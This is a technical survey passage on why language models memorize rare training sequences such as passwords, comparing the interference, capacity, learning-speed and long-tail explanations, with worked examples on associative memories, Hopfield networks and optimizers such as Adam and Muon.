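| Every pair, in proportion to its frequency | d^(−(α−1)/(2α)) | d^(−1/4) |
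| Only the most frequent pairs, about d of them, with equal strength | d^(−(α−1)) | d^(−1) |

Storing inputs in proportion to their frequency corresponds to the repetition counts of the interference view, and it performs poorly. An input survives only if its frequency exceeds about 1/√d of the highest frequency. Under Zipf's law, only the d^(1/(2α)) most frequent inputs do, which is about ten for α = 2 and d = 10,000. The third scheme would keep thousands, because it leaves out the rare pairs and gives the most frequent ones no extra strength. For the worst-case arrangement of answers, no choice of strengths achieves a better rate than the third scheme.

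In simulations with 100 inputs and five answers, proportional storage did better than equal storage when d was small, because it kept the memory from overflowing. It did worse when d was large, because it stored rare pairs too weakly even though there was room for them.

The third scheme stores only about d pairs in a matrix with d² weights, while the linear memories of the previous section held a number proportional to d²/ln n. The difference comes from shared answers. Pairs that share an answer have identical values, so only the overlap between keys weakens their contribution to that answer's score, leaving about 1/√d instead of 1/d. If a fixed fraction f of n equally strong pairs share one answer, that answer's score has a standard deviation of about √(fn/d), which reaches 1 at n = d/f. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024)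 proves a capacity of order d², up to logarithms, when every input has its own answer, and notes that capacity can otherwise be as low as d.

Shared answers matter in language because a few common words follow a large share of all prefixes. Suppose that 5% of the pairs in the example with d = 1,000 have the same common word as their answer, and that these pairs are representative of the rest. The standard deviation of that word's score is then about 21, compared with 3.0 for other candidates. The word would score higher than the secret with five copies for about 40% of keys. Even for pairs with 30 copies, it would score higher than the correct answer about 8% of the time.

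Cabannes and colleagues also show that these limits depend on the keys being random. If training can change the keys, it can give each input the vector of its correct answer as its key. A memory with d = 2 then handled all 100 inputs without error. For a random password, this mostly moves the problem to the earlier layers, which compute the key from the prefix and would have to contain the password in their weights.

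Zipf's law also violates the assumption that no competitor dominates, even if every pair has its own answer. The weighted retrieval condition alone would let about d^(1/α) pairs survive, but interference from the most frequent pair reduces this to about d^(1/(2α)). Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* that one step of ordinary gradient descent recovers on the order of d^(1/(2α)) pairs, although other optimizers can recover far more.

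The error rates of Cabannes and colleagues may not apply to real text. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of about 0.94 in two standard text collections, below the value of 1 that those rates require. With an exponent below 1, the most common items cover a shrinking share of the text as the vocabulary grows, so storing only those items helps less. The most frequent item is still a problem, because at an exponent of 0.94 it accounts for more than half of the sum of squares. These exponents describe single tokens, and the repetition counts of long passages may be distributed differently.

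### Four predictions

For a language model, the number of weights takes the place of d². The interference view then predicts the following:

1. **There is a critical repetition count.** A model reproduces sequences well above it and fails to reproduce those well below it, with a gradual transition in between.
2. **The critical count rises with the square root of the summed squared counts of the training data.** If that sum quadruples, a secret needs twice as many copies. A few heavily repeated texts can therefore matter more than a great many texts that occur once.
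3. **The critical count falls as the model grows.** It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights should reproduce sequences with half as many copies.
4. **Thinning out other text makes a rare secret easier to retrieve.** The effect is clearest if the secret keeps all its copies. If it loses them too, its rank among the candidates can still improve, as long as the interference shrinks by a larger factor than its own count.

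## The ample-capacity view: nonlinear memories can hold far more

The critical repetition count comes from linear memories, in which weak matches with many frequent texts add up to strong interference. On the ample-capacity view, language models need not have this problem, because transformers apply nonlinear functions in every layer, and a suitable nonlinear function can reduce weak matches to almost nothing. A software license with thousands of copies would then barely change the scores after "Maria's door code is", and a code that occurred only once could still be recalled. Some nonlinear memories have a capacity that grows exponentially with their size, so no realistic training set would fill them, and rarity would not protect a secret.

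### How a sharper function suppresses competitors

Omar's key overlaps with Maria's by 0.6, so in a linear memory two copies of his pair outweigh one copy of hers. A nonlinear memory could instead store each pair separately and weight its value by the number of copies times a sharper function of the match, x.

| Function | Weight of Omar's pair relative to Maria's | Copies of Omar's pair that outweigh one of Maria's |
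|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 2 |
| x² | 0.36 | 3 |
| x⁴ | 0.13 | 8 |
| x⁸ | 0.017 | 60 |
| e^(10x) | 0.018 | 55 |
| e^(20x) | 0.00034 | 2,981 |

Random keys overlap much less than 0.6, so even mild sharpening has a large effect on them. In the earlier example with d = 1,000 and 110,000 pairs, squaring the match lowers the critical count from 14.5 to about 0.8. Cubing it lowers the count to about 0.06, which is low enough for the memory to retrieve every pair. Without sharpening, the cookie notice with 10,000 copies beat a secret with 60 copies for 42% of keys. After cubing, it would almost never beat that secret, but it would still beat a secret with a single copy for about 7% of keys.

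### From powers to exponentials

*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) builds this idea into the Hopfield network. Each state of the N neurons has an energy equal to minus the sum of F(match) over all stored patterns, where the match is the dot product of a pattern with the current state. Each neuron in turn takes the value that gives the lower energy. With F(x) = x², this is the ordinary Hopfield network. With F(x) = xⁿ and n above 2, the energy falls more steeply near each pattern, so more patterns fit before they start to merge.

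The capacity again depends on comparing a signal with interference. Put the network into one of K random patterns and flip one neuron. The match with that pattern drops from N to N − 2, which raises the energy by about 2nN^(n−1). The other patterns match the state only by about √N, and their combined effect on the energy has a standard deviation of

2n × √((2n − 3)!! × K × N^(n−1))

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. If a typical pattern must be recalled without any errors, the limit is

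K ≈ N^(n−1) / (2 × (2n − 3)!! × ln N)

For 10,000 neurons, this gives 543 patterns at n = 2, about 1.8 million at n = 3 and about 3.6 billion at n = 4.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, proved this result for a closely related network and then replaced the power with an exponential, F(x) = e^x. In a network of 100 neurons, the correct pattern then contributes e^100 to the sum, while a pattern with a typical chance match of 10 contributes e^10, about 10³⁹ times less. Demircigil and colleagues proved that a large network of N neurons can store almost 2^(N/2) random patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 100. With 2⁵⁰ random patterns, the chance that at least two are identical is already about 39%.

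Demircigil and colleagues showed that the network can still repair a damaged cue if it stores fewer patterns. With a tenth of the neurons wrong, their formula allows about e^(0.18N) patterns, or roughly 100 million for N = 100.

### Attention as a retrieval step

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) extended the exponential memory from binary patterns to vectors of real numbers. To retrieve a pattern, its network multiplies the match between the cue and each stored pattern by a constant β, then takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials (a softmax). It then averages the stored patterns, using these numbers as weights. A transformer's attention layer does the same calculation with β = 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in its keys, except that it averages values computed from the patterns rather than the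 patterns themselves.

The sharpness β only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of patterns. Suppose a cue has a match score of 1 with the correct pattern and about 0 with each of 110,000 others. At β = 10, the correct pattern gets only 17% of the total weight, but at β = 20 it gets more than 99.9%.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on capacity that grows exponentially with d. For β = 1 and patterns of length √(d − 1), it guarantees only about 11 patterns at d = 75, but about 3 × 10³⁰ at d = 1,000.

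These guarantees require well-separated patterns. When patterns lie close together, the network settles on a blend of them. At β = 20, another pattern with a match of 0.95 gets 37% as much weight as the correct one, so the values for two nearly identical prefixes would mix. In trained transformers, Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers mostly average over everything and those in higher layers average over subsets, so neither group performs an exact lookup of one stored item.

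### Where a memory keeps its patterns

The exponential capacities are measured against the number of neurons or the length of a vector, and they leave out the storage the patterns need. Both the energy and the softmax average include every stored pattern. The 1.8 million patterns in the network with n = 3 have 10,000 entries each, or 18 billion in total, while an ordinary Hopfield network of that size has 100 million connections. One could instead sum the patterns into a single table, but for n = 3 the table would need a trillion entries, one for every triple of neurons.

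In the example with d = 1,000, storing the keys and values of all 110,000 pairs takes 220 million numbers. With that many weights, even the plain outer-product rule could retrieve a typical pair with one copy, and the best matrix needs only about 2.6 million weights. So the sharp function removes the interference but takes more storage than a well-chosen linear memory.

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) notes that the capacity of the usual dense memories is at most proportional to their number of hidden neurons, and proposes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with that number. The network can't hold exponentially many arbitrary patterns, because its weights don't contain enough bits to specify them. The patterns must share some structure, like the cliques that Hillar and Tran stored, and random passwords have no such structure.

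Attention takes its keys from the current prompt, so its capacity concerns how well a model can look things up in that prompt, not in its training data. An ordinary language model keeps only its weights, but *Hopular* (2022) describes a network for tabular data that stores its whole training set in each layer and retrieves from it through attention.

Feed-forward layers do have keys that stay fixed after training, but not many. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 65,536 of them, far fewer than the prefixes in its training text. Krotov and Hopfield showed that a memory with power n corresponds to a feed-forward layer whose activation function has power n − 1. An activation function that only sets negative numbers to zero has power 1, so it corresponds to n = 2, the power of the ordinary Hopfield network.

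Training does not have to store training examples in these keys either. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At n = 2 or 3, the memories did not look like digits, and the network recognized an image by combining many of them. At high n, the memories became prototypes of whole digits. There were 30 images for every memory, so even these networks could not keep a separate copy of each image.

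### Modeling transformer blocks as memories of the training data

In *Beyond Scaling Laws*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2024) connect associative memory to training data, a connection the ample-capacity view depends on. They treat the training samples as the stored patterns and model each transformer block as an approximate search for the sample nearest to the input. They combine the layers into one energy function and derive a minimum achievable loss of about 1 under specific conditions. To support the theory, they trained GPT-2 on different amounts of data and smaller transformers on 2 million tokens.

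Niu and colleagues assume much of what the ample-capacity view has to show. They start from the observation that models tend to memorize their training patterns, so their framework cannot be evidence that a model will memorize a particular password. A block can search the training samples only if its weights encode each one distinctly, and the energy function does not explain how a limited number of weights could do this.

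The predicted loss also fits poorly with verbatim recall. If it is measured per token with natural logarithms, a loss of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37. A 50-token passage would then have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², whereas a model that could recite its training text would have a loss near zero.

A later version of *Beyond Scaling Laws* derives that the best number of parameters for memorizing well-separated patterns grows at most with the square of the data set's size. At that maximum rate, ten times as much data would require a hundred times as many parameters, so capacity would not be ample.

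### Feed-forward layers that store as many associations as they have weights

A more modest version of the view has much better support. Nichani and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer of width m, acting on vectors of length d, can store a number of associations proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors. The layer has 2md weights, so its capacity is roughly proportional to its size. A single matrix has only d² weights, but a feed-forward layer can be widened to hold more associations.

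Their construction fills the first matrix with random numbers, so each hidden neuron responds to a random direction. The neuron's value vector is a sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by a polynomial of degree k in the neuron's response to that answer's key. When the layer adds up its neurons, the random parts largely cancel, and each answer gets a weight of roughly its match raised to the power k. The layer imitates a dense memory without reserving a neuron for each pair. But a higher power needs a wider layer, because the width m must be about d^k. Standard transformers use a width of 4d, which for d = 1,000 corresponds to a k of only 1.2.

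Nichani and colleagues also trained such layers and measured the largest number of associations that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. This number scaled as predicted.

They extended the theory to a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "Maria" and "door code", hidden among irrelevant tokens. Attention picks out the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. In experiments with models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of parameters, and attention weights could partly replace feed-forward weights. The construction also works when many facts share an answer, which severely reduces the capacity of a linear memory, as long as the feed-forward layer's width is at least about the number of facts that share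 the most common answer.

No design can do fundamentally better on random facts, because any memory needs N × log₂ M bits to specify one of M equally likely answers for each of N inputs. Nichani and colleagues show that a memory with fewer bits minimizes its expected loss, up to logarithmic factors, by storing the most frequent associations and dropping the rest.

A random password of eight letters and digits contains about 48 bits, so a model with a billion weights could hold about 20 million such passwords at just one bit per weight. The model easily has room for any one of them. But its capacity is limited and shared with the rest of the training text, and storing text that occurs more often lowers the loss more per bit than storing a password that occurs twice.

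The budget view and the interference view differ on the effect of repetition. In a linear memory that adds up outer products, a license with 30 copies interferes as much as 900 single texts. Under the budget view, the 30 copies take up no more room than one. Removing the duplicates would therefore free no space for a secret, although the secret might then rank higher among the things worth storing.

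A model can also have room for a fact without having learned it yet. Nichani and colleagues analyzed the training of a simplified attention model and found an intermediate stage in which the model uses the relation and ignores the subject. When asked for a country's capital, it gives the capital of a random country. A model at this stage would complete "Maria's door code is" with someone else's door code.

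### Storing facts in the embeddings

The capacity results so far assume that the vectors for "Maria" and "door code" are random and fixed. Real models learn these vectors, called embeddings, and can store facts in them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that stores R facts about each of N subjects. Each subject's embedding contains all R facts about it, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one that answers the current question. The embeddings need only about 6R ln N dimensions, and the feed-forward layer can be equally narrow.

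Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this apparent escape from the linear limit uses a similar total number of parameters, because the facts have moved from the feed-forward layer into the embedding table, which has a row for every subject. In their experiments, models with 4,096 subjects and 16 facts per subject learned every fact at d = 128, with embedding tables that held about eight numbers per fact. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the models needed d = 512.

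A swap experiment showed that the feed-forward layer had learned to select answers. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts and changed only the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. It could not have done this if the feed-forward layer had stored the old facts as key-value pairs.

With this kind of storage, different items interfere with one another. When the embeddings were too small, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. If such a model got Maria's door code wrong, it would thus be more likely to give her birthday than Omar's code. When the model got a question wrong at d = 48, the correct answer still had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096 (an exposure of 10.4 out of a possible 12), so a secret could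 be easy to guess even when the model answers incorrectly.

It's less clear how much of this applies to rare secrets in real models. In the experiments, each subject was a single token with its own row in the table, and every fact was equally frequent. A name in real text often spans several tokens, so earlier layers must build a vector for it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in five pretrained language models, a linear map could often recover a person's attributes from such vectors, most successfully in the middle and later layers. These were documented facts about real people, companies and other entities, and the result is only a correlation, because the causal tests were run only on the small models.

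### From recalling training text to producing new text

In an ordinary Hopfield network, storing too many patterns destroys all of them. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, report a different outcome for diffusion language models. These models turn a sequence of random tokens into text over many steps, revising all positions at once. To test them as associative memories, the researchers replaced some tokens of a known sentence with random ones and measured how many the model restored.

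They trained 162 models in three sizes on between 0.01% and 100% of a billion-word text collection. With little data, the models recovered training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones. As the data grew, recovery of training sentences fell and recovery of unseen sentences rose, until the two rates matched. Larger models needed more data to reach that point. Even then, some tokens remained very stable. The researchers suspect these are function words and parts of common idioms.

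The models that had passed this point still restored much of the corrupted text, but they did it equally well for sentences they had never seen. By the definition of verbatim memorization, they no longer memorized the typical training sentence. This does not show whether they would memorize a random password, because knowledge of English helps a model restore an ordinary sentence but not a password. Pham and colleagues also stress that recovery differs from extraction, because it starts close to the target sentence and does not measure how often a model would reach that sentence from pure noise.

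The shift resembles a memory running out of capacity, and the delay in larger models fits that explanation. But all the models had the same training schedule of up to a million steps, so a model trained on 1% of the data saw each sentence about a hundred times as often as one trained on all of it. The experiment therefore changed load and repetition count together.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) suggests that repetition may matter more. In its experiments, diffusion models were trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, and the time until they began to copy training examples grew in proportion to the number of examples, so each example needed roughly the same number of repetitions before the model memorized it. With enough data, the models produced valid new sequences before they began copying, so a model that reproduces no training examples at the end of training may have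 stopped before it reached the copying stage.

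## The learning-speed view: memorization depends on how training writes

A model with room for Maria's door code still has to learn it from the few times it occurs. Capacity calculations describe what the best possible weights could hold, and the interference view assumes that every copy adds the same amount to a stored pair. On the learning-speed view, whether a model memorizes a rare secret depends on how much each presentation (each use of a sequence in training) writes into the weights. That amount varies with the model's size, what it has already learned, and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. One model could therefore memorize a secret from a single presentation, while another trained on the same text might need more than a hundred.

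### Random strings that become easier to memorize

The clearest evidence comes from the random-string experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. They generated 100,000 strings of 100 random bits and trained transformers to predict each next bit, which a model can only do by memorizing. The strings followed Zipf's law, so the k-th most common one occurred 1/k as often as the first. Some models had 12 layers, and others had one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. A string counted as memorized once a model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. This threshold is strict for rare strings, because a model may have to guess 17 bits before it has enough to identify one of the 100,000 strings.

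Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter in the one-layer models and 1 bit in the 12-layer models. Unexpectedly, rarer strings needed fewer presentations. The number needed was proportional to k^(−0.7) in the 12-layer models and k^(−0.85) in the one-layer models, where k is the string's frequency rank (1 for the most common). The 1,000th most common string therefore needed about 1/126 as many presentations as the most common one in the 12-layer models, and about 1/355 as many in the one-layer models. Models of all sizes had nearly the same exponent, but in larger models the trend extended to rarer strings before it leveled off.

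Rare strings reach the threshold later in training, so these exponents indicate how fast memorization speeds up. Suppose a presentation at time t writes an amount proportional to t^β. By time τ, string k has then accumulated an amount proportional to τ^(β+1)/k, and the model has memorized it when this reaches some fixed level. Solving for τ and multiplying by the string's frequency gives

presentations needed ∝ k^(−β/(β+1))

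The measured exponents correspond to a β of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. While the trend lasts, doubling the training time therefore multiplies the amount written per presentation by about 5 and 50, respectively.

The comparison between common and rare strings makes common strings look harder to memorize than they were. Each training step averaged the gradients of a batch of 256 strings, and the most common string appeared about 21 times in a typical batch, so all 21 presentations went into a single update.

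A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing strings of equal rank. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then rose much faster than it had at the start of training. The new strings needed fewer presentations than original strings of the same rank. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after one presentation, but the average string needed more. Nguyen and colleagues call this speedup meta-memorization, because practice at memorizing some strings makes it easier to memorize others.

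### What the models learn from practice

In the earlier swap test, restoring the old feed-forward weights brought back some accuracy on the old strings, even with the later attention weights. The old feed-forward weights therefore held at least some of those strings, and the later attention layer still produced cues that could retrieve them.

Other tests suggest that the improvement is in these cues. Nguyen and colleagues showed the one-layer models 1,000 new strings and trained a simple classifier to identify each string from the attention layer's output. Its accuracy passed 80% early in training and kept rising. They also copied the models at many points in training, froze each copy's attention weights, and trained only the feed-forward weights on unseen strings. Later copies learned more of these strings, and the copies whose attention outputs were easiest to tell apart learned the most.

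Many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) had learned to read from fixed positions in the string, however long the prefix was. The feed-forward layer therefore received similar information at every step. In associative memory terms, practice gives a model keys that differ between strings and are stable within each string.

To test this account, Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified dense associative memory that keeps a list of recent training strings and learns only how to compute keys and cues. This memory also recovered faster after a change of strings, and the speedup was larger with more heads. Better keys are therefore enough to produce the speedup. But the memory is designed to store every string perfectly at its first presentation, so it cannot explain how gradient descent sometimes does this in a real network.

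### From a critical count to a critical strength

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed critical repetition count. The interference condition compares a pair's count with the counts of all other pairs, so every copy counts equally, whenever it occurs. If the amount written per copy changes during training, the condition has to use the total amount written instead. There could still be a critical strength, but the number of copies needed to reach it would depend on when they occur. On the 12-layer trend, training on one copy at the end writes as much as training on five copies halfway through.

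It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Nguyen and colleagues kept the learning rate, which scales each weight update, constant. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training, so copies seen late change the weights less. Their models were also trained only on random strings, whereas most of a language model's training text rewards learning patterns. Web text does contain many arbitrary strings, such as phone numbers and product codes, but nobody has shown that they provide enough practice at memorizing.

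### Larger models need fewer passes over real text

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, had already found that larger language models memorize faster. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how many passes over the data each model needed before its top prediction was correct for 90% of the training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. When the target was 40%, every model reached it within a few passes, and model size made almost no difference.

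Tirumala and colleagues trained models of several sizes at a range of learning rates to test whether differences in learning rate explained why larger models memorized faster. Very low and very high rates slowed memorization, but larger models were still faster at any given rate, and learning rate affected them less.

They also put a unique number in front of every training passage, and a 125-million-parameter model memorized the passages faster. Part of the gain came from the larger vocabulary that the numbers required, since adding the new tokens without using them also helped. Putting the numbers in front of the passages helped further, as one would expect if the numbers made the keys more distinct.

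Their measure counts every correct prediction on training text, including those a model could make from general patterns in English. Larger models capture these patterns better, which could account for some of their apparent speed. The patterns don't help predict the random strings, and size still makes a difference there. Tirumala and colleagues also report that models learn nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives. This finding may not extend to numeric secrets, because many numerals in Wikipedia are dates, which are probably easier to predict than a random code.

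### How the optimizer weights a rare pair

Nguyen and colleagues trained all their models with Adam, for years the most common optimizer for language models. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far as the rest. Theorists often simplify Adam to sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

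Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales the update of a whole matrix. Any matrix is a sum of outer products between mutually orthogonal directions, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to approximately 1, so their directions have about the same strength.

Suppose Maria's pair is the rare secret, Omar's pair occurs nine times as often, and their keys are orthogonal. If there are many candidate answers, the first gradient step is roughly the sum of the two outer products, weighted by frequency. With keys and values of (1, 0) for Maria and (0, 1) for Omar, the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 9). Its singular values are 1 and 9, so gradient descent writes Omar's pair nine times as strongly. Sign descent and Muon both replace the 9 with a 1, so they write the two pairs equally strongly.

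If we rotate the vectors so that Maria's key and value are both (0.71, 0.71) and Omar's are both (0.71, −0.71), her vectors are still orthogonal to his, but each weight now contributes to both pairs. The update has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which sign descent reduces to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying that matrix by Maria's key gives (0, 0), so sign descent stores nothing about her code. The singular values are still 1 and 9, and Muon again makes them equal.

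| Optimizer | Scores of Omar's and Maria's answers, separate weights | Scores of Omar's and Maria's answers, shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Sign descent | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, studied how such memories train, again with orthogonal keys. Under gradient descent, an item's loss at step t is proportional to 1/(pt), where p is the item's frequency. Since pt is the number of presentations so far, every item needs the same number of presentations to reach a given loss, however rare it is. Under Muon, every item's loss falls exponentially at the same rate, so all items reach a given loss at the same step, and an item that occurs a tenth as often needs a tenth as many presentations.

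The exponent that Nguyen and colleagues measured would be 0 under gradient descent and 1 under Muon. They found values of 0.7 and 0.85 under Adam. Part of the advantage of rare strings could therefore come from Adam evening out the frequencies rather than from practice. This is a weaker explanation for the speedup after the change of strings, because the optimizer and the frequencies stayed the same.

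Choosing a learning rate involves a trade-off if the training data contain errors. Li, Wang and colleagues gave some queries a random answer and found that a higher rate under Muon shortens the initial descent but leaves larger fluctuations afterwards. The duration of the descent is inversely proportional to the rate, while the excess loss from the fluctuations grows with the square of the rate.

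### Rare facts under Muon, Adam and gradient descent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested gradient descent, Adam and Muon on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. Some people appeared far more often than others, following a power law. A model with 160 million parameters answered questions about facts such as birthdays and employers. All three optimizers soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest people, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did much better still. The score depended only on the first token of each answer, so it does not show whether the models could recite a long string.

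Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon. They trained models of the same size on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the others. Using Muon for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content between positions produced about 94% of the improvement in loss from using it throughout. Using it only for the matrices that compute attention weights produced about 9%. Muon therefore helps most in the matrices that researchers regard as associative memories. In the biography test, its gains on rare people also came mainly from these matrices.

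Their theory considers a single update to a linear memory with orthogonal keys, scaled so that the best-learned pair has a probability close to 1. With Muon, the worst-learned pair's probability is then almost as high. With gradient descent, if 20% of the pairs account for 80% of the data, the worst-learned pair's probability shrinks almost in proportion to the number of pairs. Sign descent can behave either way, depending on whether the pairs share weights, as in the example with Maria and Omar.

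### More pairs than dimensions, and the effect of batch size

With orthogonal keys, a memory can hold at most d pairs. Kim and colleagues instead used random keys and pairs whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent α above 1. They proved that one step of Muon recovers about d^(1+1/(2α)) pairs, d times as many as one step of gradient descent. For α = 2 and d = 1,000, that is about 5,600 pairs compared with 6, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Muon recovers more because it amplifies the many small singular values, which contain most of the update's information about rare pairs.

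This advantage requires large batches, since a step cannot store a pair that its batch does not contain. In the same example, a batch of 10,000 is likely to contain only about the 100 most frequent pairs, so Muon can recover only about 100 pairs. Increasing the batch size stops helping gradient descent at about √d, or 32, but keeps helping Muon up to about d^(α+1/2), or 30 million.

Batch size could therefore affect secrets in opposite ways. A secret that occurs once in a batch of B sequences has a weight of 1/B in the averaged gradient, so larger batches dilute it unless the learning rate rises to compensate. Muon can undo part of this dilution if the secret's direction differs enough from the others. But when Kim and colleagues trained small transformers to copy associations from their prompts, Muon reached nearly perfect accuracy at smaller batch sizes than the other optimizers did. They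 attribute this mismatch with their theory to the different task.

The gap also narrows as training continues. In a simplified version of the dynamics, where pairs drop out of the gradient once the memory has recovered them, gradient descent needs about four steps to recover d pairs when α = 2, while Muon recovers more than d in one. After that, both approach the limit of about d² at a similar pace. In this analysis, rare pairs contribute to every step, but during a single pass over real data, a secret with two copies contributes to at most two updates, so gradient descent has little opportunity to catch up on it.

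### Tests on arbitrary text

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether Muon makes a model memorize more secrets. Liu and colleagues split 40 million tokens of web text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and shuffled the tokens in about half of the blocks. Shuffling destroys the patterns of English, so a model can reproduce these blocks only from memory. They trained models with about 123 million parameters, gave them 128 tokens from a training block, and checked whether greedy decoding continued the block exactly. The table includes AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

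| Optimizer | Shuffled text, 8 tokens exact | Shuffled text, 16 tokens exact | Ordinary text, 8 tokens exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 12.2% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| AdamW | 7.0% | 2.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient descent | 1.3% | 0.0% | 60.3% |

Muon was best on shuffled text and worst on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained with Muon starts memorizing before it has fully learned the patterns of the language. A random password resembles shuffled text more than prose, so the result suggests that Muon would make passwords easier to extract. But Liu and colleagues chose each optimizer's learning rate for its accuracy on ordinary text, and other rates might have changed the gaps between optimizers on shuffled text. They also did not vary repetition counts, so the experiment does not test whether Muon favors rare sequences over frequent ones.

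No known experiment compares the exposure of canaries under Muon and Adam. The question matters in practice because, according to Liu and colleagues, recent models from Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek were trained at large scale with Muon.

An advantage during the main phase of training may not last through fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller, specialized data set that usually follows. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 initial training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave the lower loss before fine-tuning. But with enough initial training data, the models trained with AdamW learned the new task better and lost less of what they had learned before. In fine-tuning on mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens of initial training data per parameter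 for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million.

They trace this to how far correct answers score above wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. In a linear memory with equally frequent pairs and a high load, one step of gradient descent makes this ratio up to 18% larger than one step of Muon does. Rare secrets learned with Muon might therefore be easier to disturb later, but the language model experiments measured average loss on ordinary text, and the theory doesn't account for differences in frequency.

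## The long-tail view: rare examples are memorized because they are rare

Storage capacity and learning speed determine whether a model can memorize a rare sequence, and the long-tail view explains why doing so is useful. If the data contain many rare types of example, a model that fails to memorize the examples it saw only once will make more mistakes on new data. Developers choose training methods that do well on new data, so they end up choosing methods that memorize. On the interference view, a model does not retain sequences below the critical repetition count, but on the long-tail view, an accurate model has to retain many of them.

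### What a single example is worth

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a theorem. The data are a mixture of many types of example, and one type might be photographs of a single bird species in flight. In the simplest version, each type has a correct label that cannot be inferred from the other types. The training method starts with no information about how common any particular type is beyond a prior, which is a distribution of the frequencies that types can have.

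Suppose one type appears exactly once among n training examples. If its frequency is α, the chance of this is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), which is highest at α = 1/n. Much more common types usually appear several times, and much rarer ones usually don't appear at all. Weighting every frequency in the prior by this chance and taking the average gives the type's expected frequency:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

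This is also the probability that the next new example belongs to the type. A model that mislabels the training example therefore has an expected error τ₁ higher than necessary. Feldman proved that these increases add up, so the excess error is at least τ₁ times the number of such examples the model mislabels.

Suppose 1,000 training examples are drawn from a mixture in which half the data come from moderately rare types and half from extremely rare ones.

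| | Moderately rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each type | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new data from those types | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Types seen exactly twice | 92 | 0.25 |

If guessing never works, a model that memorizes every training example gets about 32% of new examples right, while one that memorizes only the types it saw at least twice gets about 13%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 184 moderately rare types. Dropping the other 500 would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, but the model can't tell them from the 184 because each of the 684 types occurred once in the data. A second copy would almost always mean that the type is moderately rare.

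Feldman also calculated the added error for 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a model that does no better than chance on those examples has an error of about 22% instead of 15%. By the same argument, a model should fit even mislabeled examples, provided that the given label is more likely to be right than any other.

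### Evidence from image classifiers

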